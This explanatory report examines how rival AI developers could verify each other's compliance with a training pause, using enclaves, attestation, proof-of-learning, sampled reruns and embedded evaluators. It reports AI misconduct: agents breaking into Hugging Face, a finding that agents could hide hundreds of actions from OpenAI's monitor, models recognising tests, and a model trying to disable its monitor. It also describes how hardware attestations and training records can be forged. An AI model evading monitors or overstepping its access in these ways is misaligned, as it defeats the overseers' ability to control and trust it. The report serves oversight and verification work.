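The enclave first creates a new pair of encryption keys and attests that they belong to it and that it has started the approved software. The developer and the auditor both check this attestation. The developer then encrypts its model so that only the enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with its questions and testing program. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall result, along with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the testing program.

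When people use the model later, it runs in another enclave, which looks up the published result and won't start if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model. Alder could no longer send the certifier a safe old model and give customers a new one, and it couldn't train on the questions because it would never see them.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared the prototype with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and with a less compressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip normally used for AI.

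| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues report that the ordinary processor costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, so the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect a finished version that uses GPUs with built-in enclaves to have an overhead of perhaps 5 times.

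The enclave may be affordable even at 48 times the GPU's cost. The test of about 25,500 prompts described earlier would involve some 5 million tokens if each prompt and its answer together came to 200. It would cost about $300 in the enclave and $6 on the GPU. Time is a bigger problem, since one enclave would need 32 days and the GPU seven hours, although several enclaves could share the work.

Model size is a bigger problem still. The prototype could hold only a small, compressed model, and Schnabl and colleagues note that GPU enclaves couldn't yet combine several GPUs, which the largest models need. They propose auditing a compressed copy, with an attestation that it came from the full model, and present this as a valid approximation. This is risky between rivals, because compression changes a model's behaviour and Alder's model might be safe only when compressed. Birch would do better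 to insist on a test of the full model, even if it's slow.

The enclave doesn't improve the test itself, so a model that recognises test questions will still recognise them there. The arrangement also covers only the copies of the model that run in enclaves, so Alder could give customers the audited model and use another for its own research.

In the prototype, everyone has to trust Amazon, which designed the enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that a sceptic can pick the attestation it trusts. This would make forgery harder but leaks more likely. If three kinds of enclave each had an independent 10% chance of being broken, the chance that Alder could forge all three attestations would be 0.1%, but there would be a 27% chance that at least one enclave was broken and could expose Alder's model or the auditor's questions.

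### The price of a forged attestation

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge attestations from current Intel server chips, pass Nvidia's check without running the work under Nvidia's protection, and take secret keys from a protected AMD machine. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

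The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's notice, also called *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research doesn't change the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't repair existing chips with an update, so the weakness will probably remain for as long as those chips are in use.

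Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. Customers had some reason to expect that protection. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes Nvidia's claim that its technology protects against infrastructure owners and "anyone with physical access to the servers". The article also identifies more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances were similarly confusing, misleading or false.

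AMD sometimes fixes problems that it considers out of scope. In December 2025 it released updates, as an extra layer of defence, for a different flaw that also required physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. It planned no updates for another, described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. In 2026 researchers presented Fabricked, an attack that forged AMD attestations without physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, a dishonest cloud company could carry it out and it worked every time.

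These prices are far too low to protect a mark between rivals. A mark that can delay a rival's training run is worth at least millions of dollars, so Birch accepting only one mark from each key wouldn't deter a developer that could steal a key for a few thousand.

Besides the equipment, Alder would have to pay for skilled people, and any of them might talk. Even so, k would still be tiny compared with V, and the hardware itself would add little to Birch's protection.

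Chip makers can also have divided loyalties as certifiers, because they sell to the developers whose machines they vouch for and are subject to their own governments. The overview of attestation mentioned above suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every chip they ship, and that a government could secretly order them to hand over the signing keys for particular machines. The overview calls this speculative, but if Alder and the chip maker were in one country and Birch in another, Birch would have reason to worry about it.

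### When the developer owns the machines

Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how the machine is physically protected. Intel gave this advice about two earlier attacks, but it applies equally here. Large cloud companies have armed guards, fingerprint or face scanners, and cameras at their data centres, which should give their customers some reassurance. An attacker would have to get equipment in and out past these protections, and several people would probably notice.

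Enclaves protect reasonably well against a stranger who has taken over the software, but Birch is worried about Alder, which has physical access to the servers if it runs its own data centre. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the overview, and Alder employs the guards, so it could carry out the attack undisturbed whenever it wanted.

Blockchain networks have already faced this problem. Several had let anyone join who could show a valid attestation from an enclave, wherever the machine was. According to the overview, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them. These networks had money at stake, so their responses are better evidence of how far an attestation can be trusted than the makers' descriptions of their products.

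One replacement is a second signature that confirms the machine's location. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines a statement from the chip maker with one from the data centre operator. Intel is developing something simpler, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the owner or operator, rather than Intel, signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, has announced a first tool for extracting the machine identities needed for the endorsement.

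This is useful to Birch if Alder rents machines from a cloud company that has no stake in the outcome. If Alder owns the machines, it signs the statement itself, and Birch learns nothing new from Alder's claim to own them. The draft specification of July 2026 recommends short validity periods, but the default in Intel's tool is five years, so a machine could be moved to another building and keep its old endorsement.

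In a project called Proof of Cloud, outside human witnesses confirm that a particular provider has particular hardware. According to the overview, this doesn't scale because someone has to verify each processor. That may matter less for two or three rivals, which could pay for many visits, but each visit confirms a machine's location only for that day.

### Shared locks, seals and sensors

Joint custody would be a stronger safeguard. Alder and an inspector could each hold one of two keys to the server room, so that neither could enter alone. Alder would then have to bribe or evade the inspector before tampering with anything. The inspector would need to have as much to lose from cheating as any other certifier, but if a $1,000 attack also required a large bribe, it would cost much more.

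Sharing the lock also protects Alder. If a neutral company held the machines instead, anyone who could open them without supervision might be able to steal Alder's model. With two locks, either company can refuse to open the door, so Birch can keep Alder from getting in alone to forge attestations, and Alder can keep anyone else from getting in to read its secrets.

Seals can reduce the number of inspectors needed. A tamper-evident enclosure shows damage if someone opens it, but someone has to check for the damage. If an inspector checks the seals on the first of each month and Alder breaks one on the second, Alder can send false attestations for most of the month. The interval between checks should therefore be no longer than Birch can tolerate being deceived.

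A tamper-responding enclosure avoids this weakness by destroying the chip when it detects an attempt to open the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart describe a design that puts a secure processor in such an enclosure beside the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it communicated with. They estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and could be added to existing chips, but warned that most of the mechanisms they discuss needed years of research.

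A seal doesn't protect against tampering that happened before it was applied. If Alder had the machine to itself for a week, it may already have the key, so seals should ideally go on at the factory. For machines Alder already owns, the overview describes a partial remedy on Intel's systems, where a reset gives the machine a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. An inspector could seal the machine, reset it and endorse only the new identity. Without the seal, Alder could open the case and steal the new key.

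Independent sensors would give Birch evidence that doesn't depend on the chips. If Alder's chips attest that they are idle but an inspector's meter shows the building drawing as much electricity as usual, something is wrong. A meter is less useful for telling permitted work from forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart think classifying jobs by power consumption would probably be difficult when a government is trying to disguise them, although temporary access to the code would help.

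Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting how fast data can enter and leave each group of chips, such as 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything outside. Text answers to users take up little data, but chips that train a model together have to exchange their adjustments to it, which can take up far more. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a full exchange is 2 trillion bytes. A connection that carries a million bytes a second, enough for about 250,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, would take 23 days to transfer that once. Blocking training methods that exchange less data would require a lower limit, and Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to improve.

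Sensors are most useful when a trick that fools the attestation doesn't help fool the sensors. If a forger has a 50% chance of getting past the attestation and, independently, a 20% chance of fooling the sensors, it gets past both 10% of the time. If the sensors send their readings through a computer that Alder controls, the two chances aren't independent, and the forger could get past both as much as 20% of the time.

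### Proving how a model was trained

Some researchers have tried to use a record of the training run itself as evidence, without relying on secret keys in chips. They want faking a record to take at least as much computation as the run it describes.

This would help with compute accounting, though it wouldn't directly show that Alder had held back, because a record of one run can't rule out another. Suppose Alder claims that a permitted run used 1 million chip-hours. If faking the record of that run takes 1 million chip-hours, Alder gains no chip-hours for a secret run. If faking it takes 100,000, Alder can use the other 900,000 for a secret run.

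Jia and Yaghini (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced a method that they said met this standard. Training changes a model in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. The developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the examples used to get from each version to the next. A verifier starts from one saved version, repeats the training with the listed examples and checks that it arrives at the next. Training also involves randomness, so an outsider who has only the final model lacks some information about how training produced it. Jia and Yaghini concluded from their analysis and experiments that forging these records would take at least as much work as training the model.

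Later in 2021, Zhang, Liu and colleagues produced valid proofs-of-learning with significantly less work than an honest proof takes (*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*). A forger could invent versions of a model and choose training examples that seemed to lead from one version to the next. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that Fang and colleagues then found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the whole approach, which researchers can't fully address until they understand the mathematics of training better. Nobody had shown how to keep the method practical for the largest training runs either.

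In 2023 Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol for proving which data a model trained on. According to *Open Problems*, it fixes the model's starting values and the order of the data. That would give Alder less freedom to invent a convenient training path afterwards. The protocol also tests what the model has memorised. A model usually does better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it hasn't seen, so a saved version that shows no such advantage on its supposed recent examples is suspect.

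Choi and colleagues tested the protocol only against single attacks, but a rival seeking a decisive lead would combine them. Making faking cost at least as much as training is therefore still a goal for these methods, and Birch shouldn't assume they have achieved it when calculating k.

### Rerunning a sample

A verifier doesn't have to repeat all of Alder's work to find out whether the register is false. Suppose that it divides the register into equal segments, of which a share x are false, and reruns m of them chosen at random. By the same reasoning as for test prompts, the probability that the verifier picks no false segment is

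(1 − x)ᵐ.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 rerun | 50 rerun | 100 rerun | 300 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The number of reruns needed depends on x, the share of segments falsified, and hardly on the size of the register. Alder's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours a month, or 7,200 segments of 1,000 chip-hours each. To hide a forbidden run of 1 million chip-hours, Alder has to falsify 1,000 segments, or about 14%. If the verifier reruns 21 segments chosen at random, Alder has a 4.3% chance of escaping detection. Those reruns take 21,000 chip-hours, about 0.3% of the month's total.

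If the verifier only needs to deter Alder, it can rerun fewer segments. With V = 100, L = 50 and k = 5, forging is unprofitable if it succeeds no more than 37% of the time, and rerunning seven segments lowers its chance of success to 35%.

Alder could instead spread the secret run over a year, so that only about 1.2% of the segments were false. The verifier would then need 258 reruns to reduce Alder's chance of escaping detection to 5%. That is 21 or 22 a month, almost the same rate as before. Spreading out the run therefore doesn't improve Alder's overall chance of escaping, although Birch may find out later.

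The calculation requires Alder to commit to the whole register before the verifier chooses the sample. Otherwise Alder could wait for the choice and do honest work only for the selected segments. Alder can commit without revealing anything by sending the hash of each version of the model as soon as it saves it. If Alder later produces a different version, the hashes won't match.

Reruns rarely match exactly, because different chips and software can round numbers differently. The verifier has to allow small differences, and a forger may be able to keep false results within that allowance. If half of all false segments passed a rerun, the verifier would need 42 reruns a month instead of 21. Allowing too little difference would cause false alarms for honest developers. If one honest segment in a thousand failed its rerun, a compliant Alder would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm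 over 258 reruns. Rerunning each failed segment a second time would probably clear up most of these.

Rerunning more segments does not help if the false segments always pass. The proofs that Zhang and colleagues made pose this danger. They take little compute to make, and a verifier that repeats the listed steps gets the right answer because the forger chose the examples to produce it. Fixing the data and its order in advance therefore matters more than enlarging the sample. The sample also includes only declared work on declared machines, so the 2,000 chips in the warehouse cannot be picked.

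The verifier needs somewhere to do the reruns. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that all the parties trust not to leak what it processes, and admit that this would be hard to achieve. Alder would send this data centre its training data, methods and partly trained models. An enclave there could hide these from the staff, and joint custody would make it harder for either side to break into the enclave. The verifier reruns so little of the work that one small data centre is enough, and these protections would be much easier to arrange there than in every building Alder owns.

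### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation produced a stated result without revealing the private inputs, and it wouldn't require a trusted chip or building. Alder could prove that a model with a certain hash gave certain answers to a test without showing anyone the model. A forger would have to break the mathematics or find a mistake in the software that checks the proof, and stealing a key from a chip wouldn't help.

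This would be the strongest of these methods if it were fast enough. Schnabl and colleagues call a system of this kind, published by South and colleagues in 2024, "orders of magnitude slower". Schnabl and colleagues' own enclave was about 110 times slower than a GPU and needed about 15 hours for 100,000 tokens. If a proof took 100 times as long as that, the same work would take 63 days. Proving a whole training run would be much harder still, because training a large model takes vastly more computation than answering a set of test questions.

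Smaller calculations are more promising. Alder might keep its register of jobs secret and prove only that the entries add up to at least 6.2 million chip-hours of permitted work. Birch could verify this without seeing Alder's projects. But the proof would show only that Alder had added correctly, and someone would still have to check the entries against the machines.

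## Rivals testing each other and evaluators working inside a company

Birch may prefer to inspect Alder directly instead of relying on a certificate or a chip's signature. Its own engineers could test Alder's models, or evaluators it trusts could work inside Alder and observe what the company does. Both options reduce Birch's reliance on documents that Alder could forge, but they make Birch more dependent on what Alder lets the engineers or evaluators see.

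### The exercise of August 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their findings on 27 August, and OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind. Each company accessed the other's models through the API, the interface outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the usual safety filters on its own models. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

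*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In the largest test, a version of Claude played the users and invented difficult situations for four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's own. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model it was scoring. OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best public models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with obvious misuse. When the tester's background instructions encouraged it, both gave detailed advice on planning terrorist attacks, usually in response to a simple request. The paper's opening summary ranks a smaller model, o4-mini, alongside o3, but its detailed account groups o4-mini with the weaker models.

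In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at respecting the order of priority among their instructions but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models*.

Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by praising OpenAI's o3, so its praise is fairly believable, though a competitor's criticism deserves more suspicion. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had agreed to act on the results. If a developer had to postpone its own training run whenever a rival passed its tests, it would have a strong reason to fail that rival.

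The comparison was also rough. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depended on seeing a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools didn't work with that model. Bowman and colleagues knew their own models better and had more access to them, so they reported broad impressions instead of precise differences. They were also somewhat reassured that the public had been using all these models for some time, which wouldn't apply to a model that Alder hadn't released.

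Birch would learn even less about Alder's training. OpenAI released GPT-5 after Anthropic had finished testing but before either company published its results. OpenAI was presumably still working on GPT-5 while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, but GPT-4o would have given the same answers if OpenAI had stopped. So Birch can use this kind of exchange to check whether Alder's current products are safe, but not whether Alder is holding back on training new models.

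### How much an auditor has to see

Even for products, questioning a model from outside becomes less reliable as models learn to recognise tests. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives this as a reason to let evaluators look inside a model as well as question it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. The table applies the levels to Alder, and its last column is an inference from what each auditor would see.

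| Level | What the auditor works from | What Alder might still hide |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly what the company provides about a particular system | A different model, or any run outside the audited system |
| AAL-2 | More private information, fewer unchecked statements and a broader view of the company | A run missing from all the records that the auditor receives |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | A deception elaborate enough to survive checks from several directions |
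| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that matters | Only minor things |

AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind, so they may be more inclined than most to see a need for more of them, though they also admit that the strongest kind of audit doesn't exist yet.

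AAL-4 comes closest to what a treaty between suspicious states would need. Birch could often manage with less, because it only has to meet its own confidence threshold. If it can tolerate one forger in ten getting through, it can act on an audit that rules out most deceptions. It would still need an estimate of how often cheating goes undetected in an AAL-2 audit, which the label alone doesn't give.

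Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview a company's staff and to see its training processes, its governance records, and how it divides computing power among projects. For Birch, the last of these is probably the most useful, because compute accounting depends on it.

### From pledges to agreements

The companies moved towards closer inspection after an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total after further invitations, or at most 18 person-days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one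 investigator later complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

According to *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian article by РБК-Україна based on Reuters reporting, OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed private information. The researchers said the changes left their main conclusions intact.

Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, tried a longer visit. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building.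 The researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes. According to a March entry in METR's list of publications, METR had already sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to do similar work.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let embedded evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that day. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they made a voluntary commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. This wording is much weaker than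 the earlier pledges, because a company could satisfy it by showing an auditor some documents.

The companies and the evaluators then argued over who would control the reports. Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. In September Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without such control. Anthropic replied that the sources' description didn't fit all its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

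Anthropic announced better terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more, can publish without approval and can publicly challenge any redactions. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Only METR had reached the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in the first tier and was reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had also named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. The details of that arrangement were still open, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

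OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, and plans a second study of OpenAI's monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

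The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms.

| Arrangement | People | What they can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two, for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without disclosing redactions on their own |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings that Anthropic can redact narrowly but can't veto |
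| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six, for four months | Selected models, relevant training records and approved staff | Two reports, with explanations of what redactions and refusals leave uncertain |

Six people working for four months put in about 500 working days in total, far more than anyone spent on the Hugging Face investigation. But a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a general audit, though six people might manage if Birch asked only whether Alder had started one particular run.

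### What employees tell an evaluator

An evaluator who suspects a secret run could search millions of records for it or ask the people who would have to work on it. Suppose 50 of Alder's employees know about a forbidden run, and each independently has a 2% chance of revealing it if the evaluator talks to them. An evaluator who can talk to all 50 has a 64% chance of hearing about it. If Alder lets the evaluator talk to only five of them, the chance drops to about 10%, and it drops further if Alder picks the five most loyal.

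Apollo works under a restriction of this kind. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This requirement would probably deter an employee who wants to report something OpenAI would prefer to hide.

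Fear can also keep employees from speaking to evaluators. Before it signed the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees could become more cautious either way. In the example, if the chance of each employee speaking fell from 2% to 0.5%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the run would fall from 64% to 22%, even with no restrictions on whom it could meet.

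Apollo also can't publish what it hears without either a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent confirmation. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is reasonable because an employee may misunderstand a project or repeat a rumour, and an honest developer shouldn't fail an audit over a mistaken remark at lunch. An attestation also makes the company answerable for the claim, so OpenAI couldn't blame a confused engineer if something it had confirmed later proved false.

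Apollo can get round a refusal by confirming the information independently. If an engineer says that a model tried to disable its monitor on a certain date, Apollo can look for the incident in the logs and publish what it finds. But OpenAI has limited the assessment to agreed claims, models and periods, so Apollo might not have access to the logs it needs to confirm a remark, even if the remark is true and important.

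### When a refusal is informative

Under certain conditions, a company that refuses to confirm a claim reveals information by refusing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate papers in 1981, and economists now call their argument unravelling.

Suppose a company knows how many times its models have tried to disable their monitors, and the number is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. The company can prove the number or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If outsiders assume that a silent company has an average record, they will guess 5. Any company with fewer than 5 incidents then does better by proving its number. The remaining silent companies have 5 or more, so outsiders raise their guess to 7.5. Companies with 5, 6 or 7 incidents now do better by proving theirs, and the guess rises to 9. This continues until only a company with 10 incidents has nothing to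 gain by disclosing its number, so outsiders can infer that any silent company has had 10.

This argument assumes that Alder loses nothing by providing proof. If that were true, Birch could ask for proof and treat a refusal as an admission of guilt. But if the proof would also reveal how Alder trains its models, an honest Alder might refuse too.

Suppose Birch thinks there is an 80% chance that Alder is complying, then asks Alder to attest that it hasn't started the run. Assume that if Alder has started the run, it refuses 90% of the time and signs a false statement 10% of the time. The table gives Birch's belief that Alder is complying after each response.

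| How often a compliant Alder refuses | Belief after a refusal | Belief after an attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 98% |
| 20% of the time | 47% | 97% |
| 60% of the time | 73% | 94% |
| 90% of the time | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, honest and dishonest companies refuse equally often, so Birch learns nothing from a refusal. A refusal is more suspicious when secrets are better protected. If Alder could show the proof privately to an evaluator who would pass on only the conclusion, it would have much less excuse for refusing.

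Birch also has to know that someone asked. In the pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions, so readers of their summary couldn't tell whether a gap meant they had found nothing or OpenAI had removed something. The problem would be worse if a company could withdraw from an assessment without public notice, because a company that expected a bad result could leave and look the same as one that had never taken part.

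Apollo's right to report a refusal fixes much of this. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But readers may not learn which statement OpenAI refused to confirm. OpenAI might decline to confirm that a model misbehaved, or it might decline to confirm an engineer's claim that no model ever has, because it isn't sure. The first refusal would be more worrying, and readers would have to judge which had happened from whatever Apollo could say about the effect on its conclusions.

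The rule also doesn't help with questions that Apollo never thinks to ask. If OpenAI leaves the one person who knows about a problem off its approved list, Apollo may never make a request that OpenAI would refuse. It would help if Apollo also reported how many of its suggested employees OpenAI rejected.

Evaluators can also refuse to give a verdict. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's public list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined in February 2026 to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A rival reading the list can see that Apollo looked at the model and wasn't willing to reach a verdict, which it couldn't have learned from a list of only completed assessments.

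### Whether the access matches the promise

Critics of the November agreements mostly compare them with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all. None could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. An ordinary employee can do both. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

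OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, pointed out the footnote. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but he agrees that the access falls short of the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The agreements probably do satisfy the accord.

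OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It points out that assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the approved list and can follow a procedure to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

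Some standards did already exist. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, had set out five conditions in September: companies should use independent evaluators with full editorial control, embed several organisations with different expertise, let them be open about their methods and findings, protect them from retaliation, and give them the access of highly privileged employees. The letter allows redactions only for a limited time and for purposes such as security and customers' privacy. It isn't binding, and many of its signatories work for evaluators, but OpenAI could have adopted its conditions. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to them on access and publication. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty fits less well, because the letter also rules out significant other business between evaluator and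 developer, and Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion in expanding this kind of work.

Apollo thinks a fully independent evaluation requires the same access an employee has, including to records a developer might want to hide, according to the Italian site TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. The site also quotes John Steidley of the research group Palisade, who gives a practical reason. If a model does well on a test of whether it allows people to shut it down, only someone who has seen the training data can tell whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. So deeper access could lower the test's false pass rate in a way that asking the model more questions can't.

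Even an employee's access might be too little for Birch, because Alder could keep a secret run within a small team without most of its staff knowing. Birch therefore has good reason to ask for the access of a highly privileged employee. The choice of what to examine also matters. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run for METR to examine, but METR can confirm that it is the largest only if it can see the others. Most of the reported access concerns how models behave and how well OpenAI supervises them, so it would be much less useful for discovering a run that OpenAI hadn't declared.

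### Proof and secrecy

States have faced the same difficulty with weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement without revealing so much that it endangers that state. An inspector who can confirm that a country has no hidden missiles may also learn where it keeps the permitted ones. If no monitoring can do both, the states keep arming, even if they would all prefer to stop. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

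A company worries more about being copied than about being attacked. If inspectors reveal how Alder trains its models, Birch can use the method as soon as the pause ends, and Alder can't make it secret again.

Losing secrets lowers the payoff for honest developers and forgers alike. The table compares three inspections, using the earlier values of 50 for the penalty, 5 for forging and 40 for complying. Honest developers pass 90% of the time. Outside tests pass 60% of forgers and reveal no secrets. Inspecting selected records passes 30% and reveals secrets worth 20 to Alder. Unrestricted access passes 4% and reveals secrets worth 60.

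| Inspection | Honest gain, V = 100 | Forger's gain, V = 100 | Honest gain, V = 1,000 | Forger's gain, V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from outside | 45 | 35 | 855 | 575 |
| Selected records | 25 | −30 | 835 | 240 |
| Unrestricted access | −15 | −109 | 795 | −73 |

When the mark is worth 100, only the inspection of selected records works. Forgers could still profit if they were tested only from outside, and an honest Alder would refuse unrestricted access. When the mark is worth 1,000, only unrestricted access deters forgers, and the mark is valuable enough for an honest Alder to accept that access. But if unrestricted access revealed secrets worth 900, Alder would refuse it, and none of the three inspections would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman describe this situation. It seems most likely between developers that are nearly level, because a single copied method could then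 decide the race.

AI companies already worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

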